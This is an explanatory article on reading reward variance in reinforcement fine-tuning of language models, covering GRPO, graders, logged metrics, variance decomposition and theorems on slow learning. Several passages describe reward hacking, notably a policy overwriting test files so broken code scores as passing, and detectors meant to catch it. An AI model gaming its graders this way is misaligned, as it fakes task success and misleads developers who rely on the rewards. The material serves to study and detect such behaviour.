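# Interpreting reward variance in reinforcement learning: stability, continued learning and reward hacking

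## How reward is used and logged in reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a language model that already succeeds at a task some of the time. The model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler, developers give the model correct answers to imitate. Rewards vary because two answers to the same question can score differently, some questions are harder than others, and the model changes during training. Developers track this variation on a dashboard during the run, and many take it as a sign that the model is learning, that training is about to break down, or that the model is collecting reward without doing the task. Published advice on how to interpret the variation conflicts.

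### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks the next action. A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The policy therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers, and running the same prompt eight times usually produces eight different answers.

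OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which covers a service the company is now winding down, divides the training cycle into sampling, grading and updating. During sampling, the software draws a batch of prompts from the training set, and the policy attempts each one several times. Each attempt, including any tool calls, is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt in one training step form a *group*. In *Monitoring RFT training*, AWS recommends eight rollouts per prompt for Amazon's Nova models. Fireworks AI, another provider, warns that fewer than four may reduce training quality.

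A *grader* then assigns each rollout a reward. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that sorts a list of dates, and the grader is a test suite that returns 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight rollouts pass, the group's mean reward is 0.375.

The update then compares each rollout with a baseline. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which much of the advice below assumes, the baseline is the group's mean reward. The three passing rollouts score above it and the five failures score below it. The size of the difference, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update acts on each rollout. The software raises the probability of the tokens in the passing answers and lowers the probability of those in the failures, then repeats the process with new prompts and the slightly changed policy. Because the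 update depends on comparing rollouts, it can't improve a model that never succeeds. OpenAI advises against reinforcement fine-tuning for models that score at the absolute minimum or maximum.

Some developers also add a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the current policy's probabilities for different answers differ from the starting model's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, states that the weight of this penalty is zero by default because several recent studies found it unnecessary.

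### Graders and the gap they leave

Graders come in three kinds, all of which appear in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an article by four AWS employees. The first is a program that, for example, runs a test suite, compares a number with the known solution or checks that the output fits a required format. The second is a trained reward model, which gives any text a single score. According to the RLHF Book, developers usually make one by fine-tuning a language model on human judgements of which of two texts is better. The third is a general language model used as a judge, which scores answers against written criteria. A judge helps where a program is too rigid. AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models* gives the example of treating "1/3", "0.333" and "one-third" as equivalent.

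Developers can combine different kinds of graders. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security with a verdict (yes, no, or needs review) and an explanation. A program scores the verdict 1 if it is correct, a second language model rates the explanation between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A correct verdict with an explanation rated 0.75 therefore receives a reward of 0.875.

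The resulting number is the *proxy reward*, and training maximises only that number. It is an imperfect measure of the *intended objective*, which is what the developers want from the model. The RLHF Book calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and the gap also exists with graders that are not learned. For mathematics problems, AWS employees suggest in a post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub that partly correct reasoning with a wrong final answer might earn 0.8, compared with 1 for a correct answer. This may help a weak model get started, but it also lets a policy earn 80% of the maximum reward without solving any problems.

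*Reward hacking* is, informally, raising the proxy reward through such a flaw without serving the intended objective. In the date-sorting example, the policy might be able to write to the folder that holds the test files. A rollout could then contain broken code but replace the tests with ones that always pass. The grader would run them and return 1, and the update would make that rollout's tokens more likely, just as it would for a correct function. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* both report experiments in which Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, learned to overwrite the tests while training in a coding environment.

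A hacked rollout can receive the same reward as an honest one, so a developer who sees only the rewards sees a rising average whether the model is hacking the reward or doing the task honestly. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026), another repost from AWS, warns that a subtly wrong reward can teach the wrong thing "while every training curve looks healthy".

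### What a training log contains

The software writes a set of summary figures after every step. The names differ between libraries, but most logs hold some version of these:

| Quantity | What it records |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average score of the rollouts in the step |
| Reward standard deviation | Typical distance of a score from the average; its square is the variance |
| KL divergence | Distance between the policy and the model that training started from |
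| Entropy | How uncertain the policy is about each next token; near zero, it gives almost the same answer every time |
| Answer length | Average number of tokens in a rollout |
| Held-out score | Average reward on prompts that play no part in the updates |

The AWS employees present a run they consider healthy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. As HKU SPACE AI Hub reproduces it, the mean reward rose from roughly 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9. The held-out score rose steeply for about 40 steps, then levelled off near 0.88. Answers shortened from about 625 tokens to 400, which the AWS employees attribute to less redundant reasoning. Entropy stayed between 0.8 and 1.1.

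Even in that run the training reward fluctuated, as its authors expected. Each step draws its prompts at random, so some batches are harder than others, and the policy is trying different strategies. Because batches vary in difficulty, OpenAI treats the training means of successive steps as not directly comparable and recommends the held-out score as the steadier measure. The sample log entry in its guide, from halfway through a 20-step run, shows a training mean of 0.42 and a held-out mean of 0.68, presumably because the two sets of prompts differ in difficulty.

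The held-out score exposes a policy that has memorised its training prompts, but it can miss reward hacking because it usually comes from the same grader as the training reward. For example, a policy that overwrites the tests on every coding problem will also score well on held-out coding problems.

The rows for KL divergence and standard deviation are less dependable than they look. TRL logs KL divergence only when the developer has turned on the KL penalty, so the figure is missing at Hugging Face's default settings. Libraries also compute the standard deviation differently. Hugging Face now computes it over the whole batch, whereas SWIFT, another open-source library, computes it within each group and then averages. All the figures are aggregates, which can hide rare behaviour. Microsoft (2026) describes long training runs with tool use in which loss, reward and mean KL can stay stable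 while rare but catastrophic behaviour grows.

### Three readings of the same curve

When the spread of rewards changes during a run, a developer who looks for guidance will find at least three answers.

AWS's monitoring guide lists "Reward variance increasing significantly over time (instability)" among its "concerning patterns". The same list includes a plateau, which AWS takes as a sign of poor learning, and a held-out reward that falls while the training reward rises, which it takes as a sign of overfitting. AWS repeats the warning about variance in its main guide to Nova fine-tuning and in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, but it never gives a threshold. The reward metrics it names for the Nova log are the mean, maximum, minimum and validation reward, but not the standard deviation. An article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub comes closest to explaining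 the instability. According to the article, if similar inputs receive widely different scores, the learning signal is noisy, the reward curve becomes jittery and the loss swings. It recommends standardising rewards within each batch, clipping extreme values and removing randomness from the grader. *Diagnosing RL Performance*, a guide for the AReaL training framework, suggests using a larger batch when the reward fluctuates, if resources allow.

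The second answer comes from rlwatch, a small open-source Python library that monitors a run and sends an alert when something looks wrong. Its developer reads a jump in variance as hacking. The reasoning in rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy* is that when a policy discovers an exploit, some rollouts use it and others do not, so the rewards either spread out suddenly or split into two clusters, one normal and one hacked. The library checks for both:

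- It skips the first 50 steps, takes the variance over the next 20 as a baseline and freezes it. A later variance above three times the baseline triggers a warning, and one above six times a critical alert.
- If the developer supplies individual rewards, it collects up to 200 of them and applies Hartigan's dip test, a statistical test of whether a distribution has a single peak. A p-value below 0.05 triggers a warning.

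rlwatch's developer warns that with a sparse reward of 0 or 1, any small variation can look like a fivefold change, and advises users with such rewards to raise the multiplier. Another detector, described in rlwatch's *Reward mean drift*, is meant to catch slower hacking. It issues a warning when the mean reward has moved in one direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. Ordinary learning can produce the same pattern, and the developer says the detector cannot distinguish it from hacking. For warnings from either detector, the developer advises reading the model's outputs.

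The third reading mostly concerns falls in reward variance. Von Csefalvay (2026), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide to monitoring GRPO, ranks the standard deviation of rewards within groups as the most important figure on the dashboard. A sudden drop, he writes, often indicates that the model has found a shortcut, a simple pattern that earns reasonable reward without real understanding of the task. A decline towards zero means *saturation*, where nearly all rollouts of a prompt get the same reward, so there is nothing left to compare. He calls this the most common way for GRPO to fail, and proposes an alert when the standard deviation falls below 0.05. He also considers a standard deviation that stays high a bad sign, because the policy is not learning to prefer the better answers. Fireworks AI applies a version of the saturation rule in its service, automatically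 stopping a job if every rollout in a full pass through the data has received the same score.

These are working rules and are presented as such. AWS gives no data on how often rising variance precedes a failed run, and von Csefalvay describes his thresholds as heuristics. The two demonstrations in rlwatch's release announcement, one on synthetic data and one on a small real model, both triggered the entropy-collapse alarm, so neither tests the reward alarm.

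In an invented run, the standard deviation of reward rises from an early value of 0.2 to 0.4, so the variance quadruples from 0.04 to 0.16. By AWS's list, the run is becoming unstable. Under rlwatch's rule, the increase triggers a warning for reward hacking but not a critical alert. A reader of von Csefalvay would wait to see whether the standard deviation falls again. If it fell to 0.1 within a few steps, they would suspect a shortcut, but rlwatch's variance alert would no longer be active. The same rise and fall could also occur without any problem if the policy first solves a new kind of problem occasionally and later solves it reliably.

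AWS's Nova guide lists increasing reward variance as a concern, but it also describes an optional feature that predicts the model's pass rate on each candidate prompt and selects the prompts closest to 50 percent. AWS recommends this feature because it maximises the variance of outcomes within each group, and lists better training stability as a benefit. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the warning is about a different variance, such as changes in the average reward between steps, but AWS does not specify which variance it means.

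## The different quantities called reward variance

In advice on reinforcement fine-tuning, the word *variance* can refer to at least five quantities. Each measures how widely a set of values spreads around its average, but the values differ:

| Quantity | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Within-prompt variance | Rewards of different rollouts for the same prompt |
| Between-prompt variance | Average rewards of different prompts |
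| Fluctuation of the mean reward | Mean rewards of successive training steps |
| Grader noise | Repeated scores for the same answer |
| Variance of the gradient estimate | Updates that different samples of rollouts would produce from the same policy |

One of these can rise while another falls. Whole training runs also differ when a developer repeats them, which is a separate matter.

### Variance within and between prompts

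*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance for a single prompt. The policy samples answers to the prompt, the grader scores them, and the variance is the average squared distance of those scores from their mean. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. Within-prompt variance measures how far apart the grader scores the answers the policy is likely to give. It depends on both the grader and the policy, so the same grader can produce a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

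Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the policy passes with probability *p*, two rollouts get different rewards with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance is half of that, *p*(1 − *p*). The variance peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is 50%, falls to 0.09 at 90%, and is zero when the policy always passes or always fails.

Between-prompt variance measures how much the average reward differs from prompt to prompt. It is large when the policy earns high rewards on some prompts and low rewards on others. GRPO does not use this variance, because it compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt.

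The *law of total variance* connects the two:

batch variance = average within-prompt variance + variance of the prompt averages

Razin and colleagues' theorems on learning speed concern the average within-prompt variance. A developer who sees only the batch variance can't tell how much of it comes from there, as three invented batches with pass/fail rewards illustrate:

| Batch | Pass rates | Within prompts | Between prompts | Batch variance |
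|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% on every prompt | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mixed | 80% on half the prompts, 20% on the rest | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Split | 100% on half the prompts, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three batches have a mean reward of 0.5 and a batch standard deviation of 0.5. In the uniform batch, nearly every group contains both passes and failures, which produces nonzero advantages. In the split batch, each group contains only passes or only failures, so every advantage is zero.

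When every reward is 0 or 1, the batch variance is *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the mean reward, so a chart of batch variance adds no information to a chart of the mean. If the mean climbs from 0.1 to 0.9, the batch variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25 at a mean of 0.5, then falls back to 0.09, whether the policy is solving the tasks or hacking the grader.

A group's average only estimates the prompt's true average, so the variance of the group averages tends to overstate the variance between prompts. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the group averages in the uniform batch would have a variance of about 0.016, even though the true pass rates are identical. With four rollouts, it would be 0.0625, a quarter of the batch variance. To correct for this, a developer can divide the estimated within-prompt variance by the number of rollouts per prompt and subtract the result from the variance of the group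 averages.

### Noise in the grader

Some of the reward variance within a prompt may come from noise in the grading rather than differences between the answers. A language model acting as judge may rate an explanation 0.7 and then, on a second reading, 0.8. Test suites can be noisy too, for example when a time limit makes the result depend on how busy the server is. In contrast, a program that compares a number with the known solution always gives the same answer the same reward.

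Developers can measure this noise by scoring stored answers twice. Half the average squared difference between the paired scores estimates the noise variance. If the noise is independent between scorings, the within-prompt variance is the real variance between answers plus the average noise variance. Suppose the policy writes the same correct function eight times, and an unreliable test suite rejects correct code 10% of the time. The expected within-prompt variance is 0.09, the same as when a reliable grader scores a policy that fails 10% of the time.

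Standard GRPO can magnify small noise, because it divides each rollout's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If eight explanations are equally good but the judge's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02, the division produces advantages of around 1. A group with four real passes and four real failures produces advantages of about the same size. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation before dividing, which prevents division by zero but hardly reduces noise of this size. Advantages that come from noise push the policy in no consistent direction, but they take up part of the update.

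The AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub recommends removing randomness from the grader, which would reduce this noise. It would not correct a consistent error, such as giving a reward of 1 to every rollout that overwrites its tests, because that error adds no noise.

### Movement of the mean reward

The mean reward in the log is an average over a few prompts and a few rollouts of each, so it moves by chance even if the policy stays the same. Its *standard error* is the typical size of that chance movement. If the software draws prompts at random from a large pool, the squared standard error is:

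between-prompt variance ÷ number of prompts + within-prompt variance ÷ total number of rollouts

Suppose each step uses 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 256 in all. If the pool resembles the uniform batch, the standard error of the mean reward is the square root of 0.25 ÷ 256, or about 0.03. If it resembles the split batch, the standard error is the square root of 0.25 ÷ 16, or 0.125, because all 16 rollouts for a prompt get the same reward and 15 of them add no information about the mean. The mixed batch falls between the two, at about 0.08.

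The mean will land within two standard errors of its true value in about 95% of steps. If the true mean is 0.5, that range is roughly 0.44 to 0.56 for the uniform pool and 0.25 to 0.75 for the split pool. The difference between two steps has a larger standard error because both means contain error. It is about 0.04 for the uniform pool and 0.18 for the split pool. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 between successive steps would therefore be strong evidence of a real change in the uniform pool but unremarkable in the split pool.

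The AReaL guide suggests using a larger batch when rewards fluctuate. By the same formula, how much this helps depends on whether the larger batch has more prompts or more rollouts per prompt. With the split pool, raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 leaves the standard error at 0.125, while raising the number of prompts from 16 to 64 halves it.

The formula doesn't cover systematic changes in the mix of prompts, which could happen if the training file is sorted by subject or difficulty. Suppose a policy passes 90% of the time on easy prompts and 30% on hard ones. If the share of easy prompts in a batch rises from half to three-quarters, the expected mean reward rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and the average within-prompt variance falls from 0.15 to 0.12, even though the policy hasn't changed.

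Mean reward can fall while a policy improves if it is computed only over prompts selected during training. NVIDIA's NeMo RL library includes a function, described in *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, that keeps only prompts whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero. Suppose a policy always solves 40 of 100 prompts, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the remaining 20. Its mean reward is 0.6 over all the prompts, but 0.5 over the 40 half-solved prompts that the function keeps. Further training then raises the pass rate to 100% on 20 of those 40 and to 25% on the 20 unsolved prompts. The mean over all 100 prompts rises to 0.75, while the mean over the prompts the function now keeps falls to 0.375. Scoring a fixed set of held-out prompts avoids the problem.

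Some monitoring code measures the variance of the reward curve. In the second part of his guide, von Csefalvay computes the variance of up to 100 recent log values and labels it an early warning of instability. He wrote that code for methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but a developer could apply the same calculation to a GRPO reward curve. The variance would rise with steady progress as well as with erratic movement. A mean reward that rose in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.9 over 100 steps would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, almost the same as the chance movement in the split pool. Removing the trend first, or using the differences between successive steps, would distinguish erratic movement from steady progress.

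### Variance of the gradient estimate

Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing reward variance with the variance of gradient estimates, which is what "variance" more commonly means in reinforcement learning research. The *gradient* is the direction and size of the change in the weights that would raise the average reward fastest. The software can't score every possible answer, so it estimates the gradient from a sample of rollouts. The estimate differs somewhat from sample to sample, and its variance measures that spread.

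A toy policy shows how far the two kinds of variance can diverge. It has one adjustable number, which a logistic function converts into a probability of passing, currently 50%. To estimate the gradient from one rollout, the software multiplies the reward by the rate at which the log-probability of the rollout's outcome changes with the adjustable number. This rate is 0.5 for a pass and −0.5 for a failure. A pass with reward 1 gives an estimate of 0.5, and a failure with reward 0 gives 0. The estimates average 0.25, the true gradient, and their variance is 0.0625.

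If the software first subtracts a baseline of 0.5, the pass has an advantage of 0.5 and the failure −0.5. Both now give a gradient estimate of 0.25, so the gradient variance is zero. If the grader instead adds 10 to every reward and the software uses no baseline, the estimates become 5.5 and −5. Their average is still 0.25, but their variance is about 27.6. The reward variance is 0.25 in all three versions.

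In real language model training, a baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate but doesn't remove it. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* describes a method related to GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others, using that average as a baseline to reduce variance. Using more rollouts also makes the gradient estimate steadier, but it doesn't change how much the policy's answers differ in reward. Advice to reduce gradient variance is therefore compatible with AWS's advice to choose prompts with high within-prompt reward variance. Hugging Face's list of GRPO metrics doesn't include the variance of the gradient estimate.

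### Reward scale and composite rewards

Multiplying every reward by a number *c* multiplies the reward variance by *c*². If a developer makes a pass worth 10 points instead of 1, the variance of an evenly split group rises from 0.25 to 25, although the policy behaves the same. One example grader in Hugging Face's documentation returns 1 or 0, and another returns 1 or −1. At the same pass rate, the second scale gives four times the variance. A fixed threshold, such as von Csefalvay's alert for a standard deviation below 0.05, therefore makes sense only for a particular scale. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the variance unchanged.

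The effect of rescaling rewards on training depends on whether the software normalises them. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by ten has almost no effect. Developers can switch off that division in TRL, but Hugging Face warns that the size of the update then depends directly on the raw reward scale. A hundredfold jump in logged variance from this rescaling could therefore accompany almost no change in training or an update ten times as large. Razin and colleagues normalise rewards in their experiments so that variance reflects how well a reward model separates answers rather than the scale of its rewards.

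Some rescaling also discards information. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* describes a library option that clips rewards to a chosen interval before rescaling them. With an upper limit of 1, raw scores of 1.2 and 1.5 both become 1. If every rollout in a group scores above the limit, the within-prompt variance becomes zero even if the raw scores differ.

A composite reward, which adds the scores of several graders, can keep varying after one of its components has stopped. The variance of the sum of two components is their separate variances plus twice their *covariance*, a measure of whether they rise and fall together. In OpenAI's example of security questions, suppose every rollout gives the wrong verdict, but the judge's ratings of the explanations have a standard deviation of 0.4. The combined reward, which averages the two scores, then has a standard deviation of 0.2. This is well above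 von Csefalvay's threshold, but the update can only favour explanations that the judge rates more highly.

Variation in one reward component can also cancel variation in another. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for a short one. If half the rollouts in a group are correct but long, and the other half are short but wrong, every rollout scores 1. Each component has a variance of 0.25, but their sum has a variance of zero, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero.

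For these reasons, von Csefalvay recommends tracking each component separately. He gives the example of format compliance reaching 100% early in a run while other parts of the reward are still improving, and suggests a warning when a component's standard deviation falls below 0.01. Hugging Face's TRL logs a mean and a standard deviation for each reward function. It can also normalise each component within its group before adding the components, but even then TRL computes the logged total from the unnormalised scores.

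### What `reward_std` reports

TRL computes the logged `reward_std` over the whole batch, while SWIFT averages it over groups. TRL's definition has changed between versions. An early edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defined it as the average standard deviation within groups. In version 0.22.1, Hugging Face made the definition depend on the `scale_rewards` setting, which controls how TRL normalises advantages. The current code ignores that setting when computing `reward_std`.

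Applied to the uniform and split batches above, with sampling error left out, these definitions give:

| Library | Definition of `reward_std` | Uniform batch | Split batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.22.1, group scaling or none | Average of the groups' standard deviations | 0.5 | 0 |
| TRL 0.22.1, batch scaling | Standard deviation of the whole batch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TRL, current | Standard deviation of the whole batch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
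| SWIFT | Average of the groups' standard deviations | 0.5 | 0 |

A developer who upgraded TRL during a project could therefore see `reward_std` jump from 0 to 0.5 with no change in the model. The upgrade would also affect von Csefalvay's saturation alert, because he describes `reward_std` as the within-group figure. That was correct for version 0.22.1 under its group setting but no longer is. With pass/fail rewards, the batch standard deviation falls below 0.05 only when more than 99.7% of all rollouts pass or more than 99.7% fail. If a run had settled into the split pattern, it would have no advantages left to learn from, but the alert would not fire.

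TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std` looks like a better measure of saturation. Hugging Face describes it as the share of samples for which the reward doesn't vary within the prompt. In the split batch, it should be 1, but under the batch setting, Hugging Face's code reports 0 because it checks the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. Even when the code checks each group, a standard deviation of zero doesn't prove that the policy has mastered or completely failed the prompt. A policy with a 90% pass rate will produce eight identical rewards about 43% of the time.

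verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, for a library that trains image-generating models, uses less ambiguous names. Its `std_mean` is the average of the group standard deviations, and its `zero_std_ratio` is the share of groups with no variation. According to the documentation, a decline in `std_mean` usually appears before `zero_std_ratio` rises sharply.

The choice between group and batch figures can also change the update. SWIFT's *REINFORCE++* documentation describes normalising advantages by the standard deviation of either the original rewards or the rewards after subtracting each group's mean. At batch level, only the original rewards include variance between prompts. Suppose 45% of prompts always pass, 45% always fail and 10% pass half the time. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the original rewards and about 0.16 after subtracting the group means. A passing rollout on a prompt that passes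 half the time would then have an advantage of 1 using the original rewards' standard deviation and about 3.2 using the other.

According to SWIFT's *GRPO* documentation, the library computes the standard deviation for each reward function over all rollouts, whereas `reward_std` averages the standard deviations within each prompt. In a run with a single reward function, a large gap between the two suggests that much of the variance lies between prompts. The gap doesn't give the exact split, because squaring an average standard deviation is not the same as averaging the variances. For example, if half the prompts have a 50% pass rate and rewards on the rest never vary, the average standard deviation is 0.25, which squares to 0.0625, but the average within-prompt variance is 0.125.

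A worked example in SWIFT's documentation gives the variance in place of the standard deviation. For a group with rewards of 0 and 1 and a mean of 0.5, it lists a standard deviation of 0.25, but the correct value is 0.5. The advantages should therefore be 1 and −1, not 2 and −2.

The most reliable option is to calculate the variances from individual rewards. Both TRL and SWIFT can save each prompt and rollout with its score from every reward function. A developer can then compute each rollout's weighted total, group the totals by prompt, and calculate the variance within and between prompts.

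## Why learning needs differences in reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning compares rollouts, so a prompt whose rollouts all get the same reward adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Researchers have proved theorems relating within-prompt reward variance to how fast a policy can improve, and have proposed several remedies for prompts whose rewards don't vary.

### The policy gradient

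For a prompt *x*, let *V*(*x*) be the policy's expected reward, π(*y* | *x*) the probability that it gives answer *y*, *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward for that answer and *b* the baseline. The *policy gradient* is

∇*V*(*x*) = average over answers *y* of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − *b*] × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make answer *y* more likely. The formula multiplies each answer's direction by its reward minus the baseline, then averages over the answers the policy would give.

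Without the rewards, these directions average to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and no change in the weights can make every answer more likely at once. A baseline can therefore reduce noise without shifting the average gradient, as *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. For the same reason, the average gradient is zero when all answers earn the same reward, whether that reward is a perfect score or the worst possible one. If a training step uses the group mean as its baseline, equal rewards make every advantage exactly zero. Without a baseline, equal nonzero rewards would still move the weights a little, but in random directions that cancel out over many steps.

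The policy gradient can also be written as the covariance between an answer's reward and its direction. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the gradient must shrink as the standard deviation of the reward shrinks. In the toy policy with one adjustable number, the gradient is *p*(1 − *p*), which equals the reward variance. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at both 99% and 1%. The slow progress does little harm at 99%, where the policy has almost nothing left to learn, but it is a problem at 1%, where the policy still has nearly everything to learn.

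### Small gradients far from the best reward

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for language models. With rewards between −1 and 1, the length of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

6 × *L* × γ × σ^(2/3)

where *L* is the answer length in tokens, γ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward on that prompt. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The covariance argument gives a stricter limit when σ is small, proportional to σ itself, so the exact power matters less than the conclusion. The expected reward doesn't appear in the formula at all. A policy can be far from the best reward and still have almost no gradient.

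σ can be small even when the policy's outputs vary. When the researchers gave pretrained models a passage and a question, the models often continued the passage instead of answering. The continuations differed, but all earned roughly the same low reward.

To see how common this was, Razin and colleagues tested two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three datasets contained many prompts whose rewards had a near-zero standard deviation and a low average. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and how much its reward later changed was 0.48 under reinforcement fine-tuning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, where the model describes a table in one sentence, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. Reinforcement fine-tuning also did worse relative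 to supervised fine-tuning on datasets where low-variance prompts were more common.

These correlations might instead arise because a language model has so many possible answers that training never samples the good ones. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then changed the correct label. For some examples, the new label was one the model had learned to give little probability, so nearly all its answers earned −1. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum.

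The models are tiny by current standards, and the study left out rewards learned from human feedback. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the theorem doesn't depend on model size.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A small gradient at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly during training. The 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues shows that it can't. When the reward variance is low, the quantities that govern how fast the gradient changes are small too. The time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of expected reward on a prompt therefore grows at least in proportion to

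(average within-prompt variance)^(−1/3)

where the average covers the training prompts under the initial policy. If that variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The result applies to the reward used in training and to any other measure of quality, including the developers' intended objective.

The second theorem concerns *accuracy*, the usual measure of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks in the right order, regardless of how far apart their scores are. Suppose a policy gives four answers, from worst to best, with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, which is perfectly accurate. Another scores them 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, which gets one of the six pairs wrong but produces 68,000 times the variance. By the formula above, the minimum training time is about 41 times longer with the perfectly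 accurate model. Razin and colleagues prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. How quickly the inaccurate model improves it depends on how often the initial policy already produces a good answer.

The third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, a grader that distinguishes fine degrees of elegance among correct proofs but gives every incorrect proof a zero would produce varied rewards for a policy that usually writes correct proofs, and almost no variation for a policy that rarely does. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy can't reflect this difference.

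All three theorems assume exact gradients, instead of estimates from a few rollouts, and *gradient flow*, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The first theorem covers ordinary language models, which generate text token by token. The other two cover only *tabular* policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. In a real model, raising the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of many others.

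The researchers tested whether the conclusions hold without these simplifications. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, as the policy and treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the ground truth. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by moving the ground-truth scores closer together without changing their order. All rewards were on a common scale.

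| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Model trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Model trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
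| Ground truth, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed ground truth improved the policy's true quality much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), using one of the trained reward models raised the ground truth reward faster than using the ground truth itself. With longer training, that advantage faded, and the true reward levelled off earlier or could start to fall.

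After one epoch, initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward. For accuracy on the policy's own answers, the correlations were −0.76 and −0.28. These figures come from a few reward models, including one that the researchers built to be accurate but slow to learn from, so they don't show that accuracy usually hurts. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain in ground-truth reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

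Further experiments paired several initial policies with four public reward models. No reward model was best for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance throughout and the largest gains in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, true quality didn't rise correspondingly. Razin and colleagues describe their experiments as covering models of up to 8 billion parameters, but that is the size of the largest reward model, and the policies they trained had at most about 3 billion.

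Multiplying all the rewards by a large number, the obvious fix, didn't change the pattern in preliminary experiments. When the true gradient is close to zero, the estimate from a few rollouts is mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards enlarges the noise along with the signal.

### The GRPO advantage

Standard GRPO performs a rescaling of this kind separately for every group, because it divides each rollout's distance from the group mean μ by the group's standard deviation σ:

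advantage = (reward − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose one of eight rollouts passes. The mean is 0.125. The pass lies 0.875 above it, and each failure lies 0.125 below. The variance is 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.109, so σ is about 0.331. The pass gets an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.331 = 2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 ÷ 0.331 = −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, arrives at 2.47 and −0.35.)

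Now suppose a judge scores seven explanations 0.800 and the eighth 0.801. The mean is 0.800125. The distances from the mean and σ are both a thousandth of what they were before, so dividing one by the other again gives advantages of 2.65 and −0.38. The update therefore gives a difference of 0.001 between two explanations the same weight as the difference between working and broken code. The small constant that Hugging Face adds to σ lowers these advantages by a little under a quarter.

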